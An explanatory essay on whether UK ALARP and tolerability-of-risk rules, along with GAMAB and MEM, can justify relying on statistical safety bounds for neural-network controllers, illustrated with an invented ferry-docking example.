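# ALARP and tolerability-of-risk frameworks as grounds for accepting probabilistic safety claims about learned controllers

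## Residual risk and probabilistic safety claims

Tolerability of risk is an approach to safety regulation that lets an organisation carry on a dangerous activity if the remaining chance of harm is below a limit and the organisation has reduced it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The best-known version comes from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates risks from work in Great Britain. HSE applied the approach to nuclear power stations and published it in 1988. *Reducing risks, protecting people* (HSE, 2001) extended it to the full range of workplace risks. The premise is that nobody can guarantee absolute safety, so no one could obey a law that required it.

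Engineers who build control systems out of neural networks often cannot prove that a controller will never do anything dangerous, but they can produce a statistical bound on how often it does. A regime that tolerates small risks seems well suited to accepting such a bound.

### What HSE means by risk

HSE distinguishes hazard from risk. A hazard is the potential for harm in a thing or activity, such as the momentum of a ship close to a quay. Risk is the chance that the hazard will harm someone or something of value "in a stipulated way". The risk of docking therefore cannot be quantified until someone specifies which harm, to whom and over what period.

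Fenders, speed limits and a watchful crew reduce risk without removing the hazard. The risk that remains after all such measures is the residual risk. *Risk acceptance*, the guidance on robots and autonomous systems from the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, requires whoever approves the operation to accept this residual risk. Some regimes have clear criteria for accepting it, and the centre gives ALARP as an example. In other regimes, the developer may need a more ad hoc justification.

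HSE calls a risk tolerable when society as a whole is willing to live with it for the sake of some benefit, confident that the risk is worth taking and that somebody is properly controlling it. Tolerating a risk in this sense is different from finding it acceptable, and individuals may still object to bearing it. HSE classes risks as unacceptable, tolerable or broadly acceptable, and has proposed numerical criteria for only a few kinds, mainly risks of death.

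Those criteria require two separate measurements. Individual risk is the yearly chance of death for one specified person, usually the most exposed. This person is generally hypothetical and has a fixed relation to the hazard, such as a commuter who takes the same boat every working day. Societal risk is the chance of accidents that kill many people at once. Fifty accidents that each kill one person may add as much to everybody's individual risk as one accident that kills fifty, but the public reacts to them differently. HSE includes the loss of trust in regulators and government after a disaster among the factors it must consider.

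British law makes the dutyholder, the organisation that creates the risk, responsible for all this because it is best placed to control that risk.

### A neural network in a feedback loop

A controller repeatedly turns measurements into commands. On a docking ferry, it takes in position, heading and speed and sets thrust and rudder angle. The ferry moves under these commands and the wind, the sensors take new measurements, and the cycle repeats in what engineers call a feedback loop. In a conventional controller, an engineer wrote the rule that connects measurements to commands, and another engineer can read it. In a learned controller, the rule is a neural network, a large function whose numerical parameters come from training. A person can learn almost nothing from reading those parameters about what the ferry will do in an unusual gust.

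Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, write such a loop in discrete time steps. Let xₜ be the state of the system at step t, u the network, F the motion that the system would have without commands, B a matrix through which the commands act, and δ the length of a step. With w for a disturbance from some permitted set, the next state is

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + (F(xₜ) + B·u(xₜ) + w)·δ.

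They define a system as safe if every run from a permitted starting state reaches the goal within a fixed number of steps and is not in an unsafe state at any step along the way. There are infinitely many possible starting states and sequences of disturbances, so simulating individual runs cannot establish that a system meets this definition.

Reachability analysis gets round this by calculating with sets of states. The analyst takes the set of all permitted starting states, applies the equation to find every state possible after one step, and repeats. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (Nath, Yin and Chou, 2025) explains that computing these sets exactly is infeasible for a nonlinear system under neural control. The tools therefore compute a sound bound, which is a larger, simpler set, often a box, that provably contains the true one. If the bound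 contains no unsafe states at any step, there is a deterministic guarantee that no run of the modelled system can reach one.

A sound bound can prove that a system avoids unsafe states, but not that it reaches one. If the box bounding the reachable states includes an unsafe state, the system may actually be able to reach that state, or the box may just be larger than the true reachable set. The analyst cannot tell which without more work.

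### Why developers offer a probability instead

The leading tools for this work, as Akinwande and colleagues describe them, bound the network's output between two linear functions, which they build up layer by layer. The bounds are exact where the network is linear and loose at every nonlinearity, so they tend to be looser for bigger networks. The excess also accumulates over time. In the step-by-step procedure that *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) calls "concrete" reachability, the set computed for one step becomes the starting set for the next, so each step inherits the excess from all the steps before it. Bounding many steps together, or splitting the starting set into small pieces and treating each separately, gives tighter results but takes more computing time, as Nath and colleagues point out.

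The practical limits are low. Nath and colleagues put them at controllers of a few hundred neurons, while the robot motion planners they wanted to verify often contain millions of parameters. *Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar and colleagues, 2026) compares two methods of training a certificate, a function whose shape proves that a controlled system will probably reach its goal safely. The method with a hard guarantee worked for systems with up to five state variables, because it divides the state space into pieces whose number grows exponentially with the number of variables. The method based on samples worked for at least ten. Akinwande and colleagues report a significant improvement with their solver, but in September 2026 they still called scalability "the central obstacle".

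A controller can sometimes be arranged so that the part to be verified is small. Nath and colleagues left the large planner unverified and put a tracking network of at most about 100 neurons between its plans and the machine. They could then verify the tracking network, including on a quadcopter model with twelve state variables. A developer who claims that a sound bound is unattainable should expect to be asked why a smaller or differently arranged controller would not be adequate.

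Most of the alternatives to sound bounds rest on sampling. The developer draws starting conditions and disturbances at random, simulates a run from each draw, and works out from the results how common violations can be. A violation here means a run that leaves the safe states. Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026), in *From Global to Local*, obtain guarantees in this way for a learned controller that flies racing drones in simulation. Applied to violations, the general form is

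Pr over samples [ Pr over runs (violation) ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − β.

The inner probability concerns future runs, of which at most a share ε leaves the safe states. The outer probability concerns the sample. A finite sample can miss the bad runs by chance, and β caps the probability of drawing a sample so misleading that the true share exceeds the stated ε. If that happens, the formula doesn't limit how far above ε the true share lies. Smith and colleagues mention 0.001 as a typical β, since lowering β takes few extra samples, while lowering ε takes many.

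Both probabilities depend on a distribution, which specifies how often each starting condition and disturbance occurs. Smith and colleagues draw their starting states uniformly from a region of possible states, which is mathematically convenient, but a drone in a race does not visit all states equally often. The distribution of conditions in actual use is called the operating distribution, and ε applies in service only to the extent that the sampled distribution resembles it and the simulator resembles the machine. A sound bound also depends on a model, but it needs no distribution because it holds for every permitted starting condition and disturbance, however rare.

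*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) reaches a similar kind of claim using conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses a model's past errors to set a margin wide enough to cover a chosen share of new errors. The resulting bound accounts for uncertainty about the starting state, errors in a learned model of the system, and limited data. It also depends on new data resembling old data, because conformal methods assume that the two are exchangeable, which means roughly that their order carries no information. Nath and colleagues object that data from systems under feedback control often break this assumption.

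Two developers could both report "99.9 per cent" and mean different things, so an engineer who receives a probability should also ask where it came from. Some probabilities are proven. The hard guarantee of Kong and colleagues is a proven lower limit on the probability that a randomly disturbed system reaches its goal safely. This probability comes from the random disturbances in their model, and it has no β attached. Their sampled method gives a weaker guarantee: with high confidence, the conditions for the certificate hold everywhere except in a small region of states, about which there is no guarantee.

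A small ε also does not limit how severe the violations can be. In *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026) examined guarantees that an estimated set of reachable states misses at most a share ε of the probability. An estimate can meet such a guarantee and still omit a thin region far from every state it includes. Ruling this out takes a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of state variables and the length of the run. Liu and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no method based on independent samples can avoid this growth.

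This result is a serious problem for anyone trying to determine where the system can go. It is less of a problem for estimating risk, because a region that the system almost never enters adds almost nothing to the frequency of accidents. But a separate analysis then has to estimate the severity of those accidents.

### The question for a regulator

Does a regime that tolerates known risk thereby license reliance on a claim of this kind?

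The law accepts a small residual risk, but a small ε does not by itself qualify as one. It specifies no harm, person or period, so it is not yet a risk in HSE's sense, and it is not residual until someone has accounted for the other protections around the network. Smith and colleagues, for instance, let the learned controller fly the drone only inside the region they have certified, and hand over to a model-based controller outside it. What the developer knows about ε is also conditional on a distribution and a simulator. Finally, HSE does not tolerate a risk just because it is small. It expects controls to meet at least the standard of relevant good practice, whatever the risk estimate.

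A regulator would also be wrong to reject every probabilistic safety claim because it falls short of proof. Doing so would hold learned controllers to a standard of absolute safety that British law does not impose on anyone.

Such questions belong in a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. HSE has increasingly required dutyholders to submit a written safety case for hazards with severe consequences. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote safety case templates for autonomous systems with machine-learned parts, on behalf of Dstl, the British government's defence laboratory. They break claims that are too vague to test, such as "the system is adequately safe", into smaller ones until evidence can bear on each directly. They also list "defeaters", reasons why a claim might fail. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think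 the claim false, while an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt it without showing that it is false. Insufficient test coverage is one of the sources of doubt they list. An (ε, β) bound serves as evidence for one of the smaller claims in a safety case, and most doubts about it are undercutting.

HSE wrote its 2001 document to explain its own decisions, not to guide dutyholders. It welcomed dutyholders who wished to follow the same approach, but asked them to allow for their different position. A company safety engineer who uses the framework is therefore adapting it.

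### An invented ferry

The rest of this discussion uses an invented example in which a neural network docks a passenger ferry. One run is one docking, and a violation is a docking in which the ferry enters an unsafe state, such as hitting the quay at a damaging speed. The network is too large to compute a useful sound bound for, so the developer makes a probabilistic claim based on a sample of simulated dockings. The ferry's operator is the dutyholder and has to decide, with the regulator, whether to rely on the claim. The example uses HSE's framework, regardless of which British authority would approve a real ferry like this.

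| Assumption (all figures invented) | Value |
|---|---|
| Dockings per year | 10,000 |
| People aboard at each docking | 50 |
| Dockings per year with the most exposed passenger aboard | 500 |
| Average chance that a violation kills any given person aboard | 0.02 |
| Developer's bound on the violation probability per docking, ε | 10⁻⁶ |
| Confidence parameter, β | 10⁻³ |

An operator can take figures like the first three from timetables and ticket records; 500 dockings would fit a commuter who crosses twice a day on 250 working days. The last two come from the developer. The chance of 0.02 has to come from a study of collisions and evacuations, and no amount of sampling the controller's behaviour would supply it.

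It is also an average, so it is consistent with quite different patterns of accidents. Nearly every violation might kill one of the 50 people aboard, or one violation in 50 might drown all of them while the rest hurt nobody. The commuter's individual risk is the same in both cases, but the societal risk differs.

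## The UK duty and the limits of tolerable risk

The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 gives every employer two broad duties. Section 2 protects employees, here the ferry's crew, and Section 3 protects anyone else the business might endanger, including passengers and people on the quay. An employer must meet both duties "so far as is reasonably practicable" (SFAIRP), but British law sets no general numerical limit on the risk that the ferry may pose to its passengers. HSE tells its inspectors to apply the same tests to SFAIRP and ALARP, although prosecutors must use the wording in the relevant legislation.

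Regulators later introduced the numerical limits. These set a maximum acceptable risk, regardless of the cost of reducing it. The courts' test has no such maximum and only weighs a risk against that cost.

### The legal test

An employer can breach section 3 without hurting anyone. In a 1993 case against the trustees of the Science Museum, the Court of Appeal held that "risk" there means the possibility of danger, not actual danger. In R v Chargot (2008), however, Lord Hope said the Act was not aimed at trivial or fanciful risks and did not try to create an environment free of all risk. The UK Supreme Court relied on his remarks in Baker v Quantum (2011), a case about hearing damage from factory noise.

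The leading authority on what is reasonably practicable, Edwards v National Coal Board (1949), predates the Act. The Court of Appeal had to decide whether a mine owner could reasonably have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. In Lord Justice Asquith's test, the owner weighs the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner may leave the measure out if there is a "gross disproportion" between them, so that the risk is insignificant relative to the sacrifice. Lord Justice Tucker added that cost counts for less as the risk grows. Old Square Chambers, a set of barristers, calls Asquith's passage the "classic statement" of the test.

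On the ferry, one such measure might be a simple device, independent of the neural network, that cuts the thrust when the ferry approaches the quay too fast. The operator would have to fit it unless the cost were grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. HSE does not let a dutyholder count its own inability to afford a measure, because that would allow poorer companies to be more dangerous.

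Asquith also placed the burden of showing gross disproportion on the owner. Under the older Factories Act, as the UK Supreme Court explained in Baker, an injured employee had to show that the workplace was unsafe, and the employer then had to show that making it safe was not reasonably practicable. HSE likewise describes reasonable practicability as a defence for the dutyholder. Once there is a material risk, therefore, nobody has to prove that the ferry's network will fail in some particular gust. The operator has to justify what it did and what it left undone, and a gap in its evidence counts against it. A probabilistic safety claim is part of that defence, so the operator must show that the probability is credible.

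Courts use judgment as well as arithmetic when they weigh a risk against the sacrifice needed to reduce it. In Marshall v Gotham (1954), a miner had died under a roof fall caused by "slickenside", a rare geological condition that nobody knew how to detect before a fall. The owner could have propped up every roof in the mine, but the House of Lords held that this was not reasonably practicable. Lord Reid took into account that the danger was very rare and that the props would have been a considerable expense, would have fallen far short of complete protection, and might have created a false sense of security. Lord Keith doubted whether the ratio of risk to sacrifice could ever settle such a case by itself.

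Marshall gives the operator of a neural network only limited support. A rare fault in the network can be as hard to find in advance as slickenside, but the operator chose the network, unlike the slickenside, which occurred naturally in the mine, and could have chosen a smaller one that was easier to verify. The Supreme Court also held in Baker that safety must be judged by the general knowledge and standards of the time. Engineers already know that a neural network can fail in conditions that its tests missed, so an operator could hardly call such a failure unforeseeable.

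### From Sizewell B to a general framework

The Edwards test sets no upper limit on risk, so on its own it could allow a severe danger to continue if every way of reducing it were ruinously expensive. Nuclear power made this gap hard to ignore. Fingleton's (2025) *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, the report of a taskforce he led for the Prime Minister, traces the numerical limits to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station. Sir Frank Layfield, who ran the inquiry, recommended in his 1987 report that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable levels of individual and social risk. HSE responded with its nuclear document of 1988, which it reissued in 1992. Safety engineers call the later general version, *Reducing risks, protecting people*, R2P2.

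HSE built the framework from three kinds of rule that regulators elsewhere had often used separately:

- An equity-based rule gives everyone a right to a certain level of protection, usually by fixing a maximum risk that nobody may exceed. It can push regulators towards unrealistic worst cases.
- A utility-based rule compares the benefits of a safety measure with its costs. It sets no upper bound on risk.
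- A technology-based rule demands state-of-the-art controls everywhere. HSE observes that such a rule would make furniture factories adopt the clean-room technology of medicine manufacturers.

HSE applies the equity-based rule to the highest risks and mainly the utility-based rule to the rest, with technological standards as a complement throughout.

HSE draws its tolerability framework as a triangle in which risk increases from bottom to top. It rules out activities in the unacceptable region at the top, whatever their benefits, unless the risk can be reduced or there are exceptional reasons to continue. For example, emergency services may briefly accept this level of risk to save lives.

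In the tolerable region below it, HSE requires the dutyholder to assess the risk using the best available scientific evidence, reduce it as low as reasonably practicable, and review it periodically in case new knowledge or techniques allow a further reduction. Periodic review is important for learned controllers because verification tools are improving quickly. A proof that nobody could compute when the ferry entered service might become practicable a few years later, and the operator would then have to reconsider the risk.

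Risks in the broadly acceptable region at the bottom resemble those that people treat as trivial in daily life. HSE would not usually press dutyholders to reduce them further, but dutyholders must still take any reasonably practicable measure.

### The figures

For risks of death, R2P2 sets the boundaries as follows:

| Boundary | What it applies to | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable above | Individual risk to a worker | 1 in 1,000 a year |
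| Unacceptable above | Individual risk to a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 a year |
| Broadly acceptable below | Individual risk to a worker or a member of the public | 1 in 1,000,000 a year |
| Intolerable above | A single accident that kills 50 or more people | 1 in 5,000 a year |

In its nuclear document, HSE set the limit for workers at the highest risk that any substantial group of them might just tolerate for a large part of their working lives. It set the limit ten times lower for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them "in the wider ...". The ferry's crew come under the workers' limit and its commuter under the public limit.

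Both upper limits are lenient. In 1999/2000 the yearly risk of death at work was about 1 in 21,000 in construction and 1 in 13,000 in agriculture and forestry, both far below 1 in 1,000. HSE admits that the limits "rarely bite", and explains that they come from the activities hardest to control and from international agreements.

The public limit looks just as generous when compared with HSE's own statistics. The average person's yearly risk of dying in a road accident was 1 in 16,800, so someone at the public limit would face a higher risk of death from a single activity than from all road traffic. For girls aged 5 to 14, the yearly risk of dying from any cause was about 1 in 8,700, which an added risk at the public limit would nearly double. A developer who reports that a controller "meets the tolerability limit" has therefore shown very little about its safety.

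The lower boundary is much more demanding. HSE set it at one in a million a year because that is tiny compared with the background risk of death, which averages about 1 in 100 a year over a lifetime. People accept risks of at least one in a million a year when they use gas and electricity or travel by air.

The criterion for large accidents has a more political origin. HSE used FN curves, graphs that show how often accidents kill N or more people for each value of N. It based the limit of 1 in 5,000 on ministers' judgement about a single place, the industrial installations on Canvey Island in the Thames estuary. Parliament had discussed reports on the danger to the surrounding population, and ministers had decided that, after improvements, the risk was just tolerable.

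HSE warns that this criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not suit other risks, such as a dam burst or a stadium crush. The invented ferry carries 50 people, so an accident that drowned everyone aboard would just reach the threshold. Although the criterion was not derived for ferries, a regulator could use it as a rough check on such accidents.

HSE also asks for more where refusing a risk costs little. When it advises planning authorities on new housing near a chemical plant, it generally opposes development if the individual risk of death is above 10 in a million a year, a tenth of the public limit. Refusing permission for unbuilt houses costs little compared with making an existing estate safer. By the same reasoning, a regulator could demand more of a new learned controller for docking a ferry than of an old ferry service, because the operator can keep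 docking the ferry as it does now if the regulator refuses the controller.

### What a figure below a limit leaves open

The limits are policy, not statute. HSE calls them guidelines to be interpreted with common sense, not rigid benchmarks. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which regulates nuclear safety in Great Britain, bases its own criteria on them. ONR acknowledges in the consultation draft of its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) that its risk framework has no legal status and exists to show inspectors where to concentrate. A court would decide whether the ferry operator had done what was reasonably practicable, and a number below the limit would only partly settle that question. Exceeding a limit does not automatically end an activity. ONR may let an existing plant run above one temporarily if the operator cannot practicably reduce the risk in the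 short term and has a clear plan to reduce it later.

The limits also cover a person's risk from the whole activity. ONR applies its framework to risks from all sources, not just radiation. HSE tells its inspectors that dutyholders should consider the "full picture", not one hazard, location or period in isolation. A commuter on the ferry could die in a docking accident, but also in a fire, a collision in open water or a fall from the gangway, and all of these risks count towards the same limit of 1 in 10,000. A developer who compares the network's contribution with the entire limit leaves no allowance for the other risks.

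Yearly averages can hide short periods of high risk. HSE assesses risk for a hypothetical person partly to stop employers from rotating people through a dangerous job until nobody's exposure looks high. ONR wants dutyholders to justify periods of heightened risk explicitly rather than rely solely on numerical estimates or on averaging over a longer time. It expects extra monitoring during such a period and a means of recovering control if things go wrong. A ferry operator that has just installed a retrained network may be in a similar position. The operator would be wise to watch the first months of dockings closely and keep the old system ready, even if the estimated risk for the year is low.

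There is also a mismatch between the limits and the kind of number a developer supplies. ONR explains that the tolerability figures came from real industrial data, so a fair comparison needs a realistic, "best estimate" of the risk. The violation probability ε is an upper bound, and the true rate in the simulator may be much lower, so comparing ε with a limit is cautious about sampling error. But differences between the simulator and the sea can make the real risk higher than ε. The operator should therefore give the regulator a best estimate as well as the bound.

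Suppose the operator deals with all this and finds that the commuter's total risk is 1 in 100,000 a year, ten times below the limit. It has shown that HSE need not treat the service as unacceptable on grounds of individual risk. To meet its duty, it must still take every further measure whose cost is not grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. If several options pass that test, HSE expects the operator to choose the option or combination with the lowest residual risk, and will not accept a significantly cheaper one that gives less protection. At 1 in a million a year, HSE usually takes little further interest, but the duty still applies.

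### How much disproportion is gross?

No court has said how far the cost of a measure must exceed its benefit to be grossly disproportionate. HSE reads the Edwards judgment as a deliberate bias towards safety and expresses that bias as a "proportion factor", the largest ratio of cost to benefit at which the dutyholder must still take the measure. With a factor of 10, for example, the dutyholder would have to pay up to ten times the value of the benefit.

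HSE believes that the factor should rise with the risk, but offers no formula and concedes that no authoritative case law considers the question. According to Fingleton, people in the nuclear industry use a factor of 10 at the upper limit and 1 at the lower level. A factor of 1 gives no bias towards safety, which is hard to reconcile with HSE's insistence that the disproportion must always be gross.

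In Baker, the Supreme Court cast doubt on the requirement of disproportion. The claim arose under the Factories Act 1961 and concerned noise below 90 decibels, a level that an official code had treated as acceptable. In the Court of Appeal, Lady Justice Smith had held that an employer must show "at least a substantial disproportion" between the cost of a precaution and the risk. She had also said that she could not see why an official view of acceptable risk should matter. Lord Mance disagreed on both points. He called the requirement of disproportion "an unjustified gloss" on a statute that only required an employer to show that he did all that was reasonably practicable. He also reasoned that weighing cost against risk only makes sense if some risk can be acceptable, and that current standards must determine how much.

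Fingleton says that Lord Mance criticised "gross disproportion", but in the UK Supreme Court judgment he criticised Smith's phrase, "substantial disproportion", which she had based on remarks in two older cases. His reasoning seems to apply to gross disproportion too, since requiring it also adds to the words of the statute. But he was interpreting an earlier Act. He also said that he did not strictly need to decide whether Smith's approach to acceptable risk was correct, because he had already decided that safety itself is relative, and his remark about disproportion comes in the same part of the judgment. Fingleton notes that people disagree about whether the remark is binding. HSE kept using the Edwards wording for years after Baker, and a prudent operator would plan on having to meet it.

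His second conclusion is more useful to anyone defending a probabilistic claim. If some risk can be acceptable and current standards help determine how much, then a regulator's published figures are relevant to the legal test but do not decide it.

### The case for a plain test of proportionality

Fingleton argues that ALARP has become a ratchet in the nuclear industry, with each improvement becoming the minimum for the next plant, because regulators and operators concentrate on "as low as" and neglect "reasonably practicable". His best evidence is the 2006 revision of the nuclear safety assessment principles. Regulators lowered target radiation doses because operators had done better than required and average doses in the industry had fallen, although the regulators' estimates of the risk from a given dose had not changed significantly.

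Fingleton gives two examples from the British assessment of the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor. In one, the designers added expensive filters that reduced emissions by one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. In the other, some inspectors objected to the position of the spent fuel pool because they treated the 30-centimetre limit on lifting fuel at Sizewell B, a different kind of reactor, as the standard. One alternative would have needed a ramp 230 metres long. ONR eventually accepted the original design, after considerable delay and expense. Fingleton does not publish the supporting evidence for his case studies, so readers cannot check whether the inspectors had better reasons than he acknowledges.

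Another of his arguments is weaker. One of ONR's lower targets, for a member of the public during normal operation, is 0.02 millisieverts of radiation a year. Fingleton objects that the average person in Britain receives over a hundred times as much, mostly from natural sources and medical procedures. ONR's target follows from the one-in-a-million boundary. If each sievert carries a 5 per cent risk of fatal cancer, the dose that corresponds to one in a million is

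0.000001 ÷ 0.05 = 0.00002 sieverts, or 0.02 millisieverts.

HSE chose one in a million because it is tiny compared with the risks of everyday life. The framework was meant to produce targets far below the natural background, so the comparison does not reveal a mistake. Fingleton's stronger point is that scientists are unsure whether the 5 per cent figure holds at such low doses.

Fingleton proposes two changes. The first is that the government, rather than regulators, would define tolerable risk for the nuclear sector, since this is a judgement about how society values the benefits and dangers of nuclear power. The government would then direct ONR to treat risks at or below the broadly acceptable level as ALARP unless there were "strong and compelling reasons" not to. The second is to use secondary legislation under the 1974 Act to replace gross disproportion with a test of what is proportionate.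 That test would cover the nature and likelihood of the hazard, the possible harm, the cost and difficulty of the measure, official guidance, and whether the measure might prevent a desirable activity. Fingleton addresses his recommendations to the nuclear sector, but the Act applies to every employer, so the ferry operator could also use the new test unless the government confined it to nuclear sites.

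The presumption about broadly acceptable risks would make a low risk estimate much more valuable to a dutyholder. At present, an operator who claims a risk of one in a million still has to consider further measures. If a similar presumption applied to ferries, the claim would normally remove that requirement, and an error in the estimate could leave passengers without a safeguard that the operator would otherwise have had to fit.

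### The case for a bias towards safety

HSE defends the bias mainly on the grounds that the comparison is imprecise. An operator can usually get a quotation for a piece of equipment, but it has to estimate the risk that the equipment would remove. If the estimate is too low, more people die than the calculation predicted, and HSE observes that such errors do more harm when the risk is high. Spending somewhat more than the estimated benefit compensates for these errors.

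This defence fits learned controllers well, but HSE's version is flawed because it lets the bias shrink as the estimated risk falls. HSE concedes in a footnote that the greatest uncertainties generally concern unlikely events with severe consequences. For example, if a network has a claimed violation probability of one in a million per docking, the estimated risk is very low, but the estimate may be badly wrong. If the bias depended only on the estimated risk, passengers would get the least protection where the operator knew least. It would make more sense to let the bias depend on the uncertainty as well. HSE leaves room for this in R2P2, where it says that the extent of the bias depends on all the circumstances and on how much precaution they warrant.

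HSE also wants the judgement to reflect societal risk, which a simple comparison of costs with expected deaths would leave out. And a plain test of proportionality would not correct the operator's conflict of interest, since the operator makes the calculation and keeps the money it saves by leaving a measure out, while the passengers bear the risk.

Fingleton says he does not want to weaken safety, and he credits the British nuclear industry with an excellent safety record. That record could mean either that the bias towards safety is larger than it needs to be or that the bias works, so it does not settle the argument.

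### Where the rules stand in 2026

HSE has withdrawn some of its older guidance from current use. In March 2025, its *Expert guidance on risk management* still listed a suite of ALARP documents for staff, written for unusual activities with no established good practice and for activities that could cause a disaster. They were therefore the natural place to look for help with a learned controller. By December 2025, HSE was describing its 2001 guidelines for inspectors, which probably include its explanation of the proportion factor, as "historical" and sending readers to the National Archives for them. This did not change the law, because the courts created the Edwards test and it applies until a court or new legislation changes it. HSE still directs readers to R2P2 for the tolerability framework.

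The UK government has so far tried to change habits in the nuclear industry. Its *Ways of Working* (2025), which officials drew up with the industry and its regulators, has one overarching principle and nine supporting ones, and none of them creates a new requirement. The overarching principle is to look for a solution that takes account of all the relevant risks and benefits and meets every legal duty. Three supporting principles concern behaviour, such as keeping an open mind about how a dutyholder demonstrates ALARP. Three concern communication, including early contact between the dutyholder and the regulator. Three concern process, such as respecting earlier decisions and giving people a route to a second opinion.

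The government wrote the document only for nuclear sites, but two of its points would also help the ferry's operator and regulator. It says both sides should agree when "enough evidence is enough", and warns that cautious assumptions can pile up in analyses of very unlikely events. Before running millions of simulated dockings, an operator who followed this advice would agree with the regulator on what the results could and could not establish.

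The government also distinguishes a dutyholder's compliance from the regulator's response. Only the risk and sacrifice within the dutyholder's own business count towards compliance with ALARP, but ONR may consider some wider factors when deciding how to respond. By that reasoning, an operator could not excuse a missing safeguard by pointing out that automated ferries are good for the economy.

ONR's draft principles respond to part of Fingleton's criticism. Until now ONR has called its lower levels "basic safety objectives", and Fingleton complained that operators and inspectors treated them as objectives, as the name suggests. ONR now proposes to call each a "regulatory focus level" and states that it is not a target. Under the draft, inspectors should not seek further improvements below it.

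The boundaries still come from R2P2. For an individual's risk of death from radiation accidents, ONR's upper level is 1 in 10,000 a year and its lower level is 1 in a million. For accidents that kill 100 or more people, the levels are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million. ONR keeps the duty to reduce risks as low as reasonably practicable, and leaves the interpretation of the case law to its other guidance. Fingleton had asked for the government's definition of tolerable risk and the new test of proportionality by June 2026, but the draft is based on neither. Its wording may change before ONR adopts it.

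ONR shows this restraint only if the estimate of risk is credible. Below the regulatory focus level, its inspectors examine only the level of risk and the arguments that support it. If the ferry's regulator took the same approach, an operator that claimed a very low risk would avoid most questions about additional safeguards, and the regulator would focus on the simulator and the choice of operating distribution.

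## Other rules for accepting residual risk

A developer who offers the docking controller to an operator abroad, or a similar controller to a railway, will meet regulators who do not use HSE's triangle. Some set a numerical risk limit for a new system, and some compare the new system with the one it replaces. Others require continued effort to reduce risk, however low it already is. Even within one industry, the rule has varied by country. *Comparison of Risk Criteria in Safety-Critical Industries* (Knochenhauer, Persson and colleagues, 2010) found that British railways mainly used ALARP, while French railways used a rule called GAMAB and German railways one called MEM. The European railway standard EN 50126-2 covers all three in an annex that serves as guidance and is labelled "informative" in SAI Global's catalogue entry for the standard, *Railway Applications* (2017).

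### At least as good as the existing system

GAMAB stands for *globalement au moins aussi bon*, "globally at least as good". The rule requires a new guided transport system, such as a metro line, to have an overall level of risk at least as good as that of any equivalent existing system, but it sets no numerical risk limit of its own.

"Globally" means that only the total risk counts, so the supplier may divide it between hazards as it likes, as Knochenhauer and colleagues point out. A docking network that knocked over more standing passengers could therefore pass if it hit the quay less often. They also read "at least" as an implicit demand for progress, and Haugen and Rausand, in their lecture slides *Risk acceptance criteria*, also say that GAMAB requires continuous improvement. Taken literally, though, the rule allows a new system to be as dangerous as the old one. Progress comes indirectly,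 because each safer system becomes the comparator for its successor. Fingleton objected to much the same ratchet in British nuclear regulation.

On the ferry, the network would be compared with the crew. The operator would need to know how often human-controlled dockings go wrong, and how badly, in the same weather and traffic that the network will face. If the network hands difficult dockings back to the captain, comparing raw accident rates makes it look safer than it is. A competent crew may also go for years without a serious collision, so one ferry's records may contain too few accidents to estimate a rate.

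Regulators of automated cars use a close relative of GAMAB. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes "positive risk balance", under which an automated vehicle must cause less risk of injury and death than a state-of-the-art vehicle with a human driver. To estimate that risk, the analyst adds up, over all the traffic scenarios the vehicle is designed for,

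exposure to the scenario × probability of a crash in it × severity of the crash.

A violation probability can contribute to the middle term, but the developer still has to supply the other two terms, as well as all three for the human driver.

A comparison with existing systems must also specify the period it covers. Junietz, Steininger and Winner (2019), in *Macroscopic Safety Requirements for Highly Automated Driving*, describe accident data that Airbus compiled for successive generations of airliner. Each new generation began with a higher rate of fatal accidents than the state of the art, but had the lowest rate after five to ten years. A regulator who had applied GAMAB to the first years of service would have rejected these aircraft.

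Junietz and colleagues conclude that nobody can prove such a system safe before its introduction, and that regulators should rely on close monitoring afterwards. Their argument doesn't address the fact that passengers in the early years bear the extra risk, while other people receive most of the later benefit. It also assumes that designs eventually stop changing much. A ferry operator that retrains its network every few months might keep returning to the dangerous early period without ever reaching the safe one.

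### A small addition to the lowest death rate

MEM, short for minimum endogenous mortality, needs no older system for comparison. It starts from the yearly death rate of the age group least likely to die, children between 5 and 15 in developed countries, which Knochenhauer and colleagues give as 2 in 10,000. The rule assumes that each person lives among 20 technical systems at once, and it allows each system at most 5 per cent of that rate:

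0.0002 × 0.05 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000 a year.

MEM's yearly limit works out to about one in a billion per hour. It is ten times stricter than HSE's upper limit for the public and ten times more lenient than HSE's broadly acceptable level. Unlike ALARP, MEM does not require further risk reduction once a system is below the limit. Outside Germany, the Swiss Federal Office of Transport recommends a risk analysis method that uses MEM, according to Global Railway Review.

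The derivation is less scientific than it looks. Nobody has counted the 20 systems, and specialists disagree on what "endogenous" covers. Knochenhauer and colleagues use it to mean death from natural causes such as illness, while Haugen and Rausand define it as death from technology, including work, transport and sport. If all 20 systems ran at their limit, they would double a child's risk of dying under the first definition, but would only account for the deaths that technology already causes under the second.

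The usual limit also relies on death rates from the 1980s. Junietz and colleagues recalculated it from recent rates and got about 2.5 in a million a year, a quarter of the usual figure. The limit therefore tightens whenever fewer children die of disease, which is only loosely related to what a ferry operator can or should do.

Under MEM, the operator would have to show that the ferry as a whole adds no more than the permitted amount to the commuter's yearly risk. If a developer could instead treat the docking network, the engine control and the radar as separate technical systems, each would receive its own allowance, and the ferry could add several times the permitted risk while every supplier complied. In the railway version, the entire railway counts as one of the 20 technical systems.

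### Failure rates per hour

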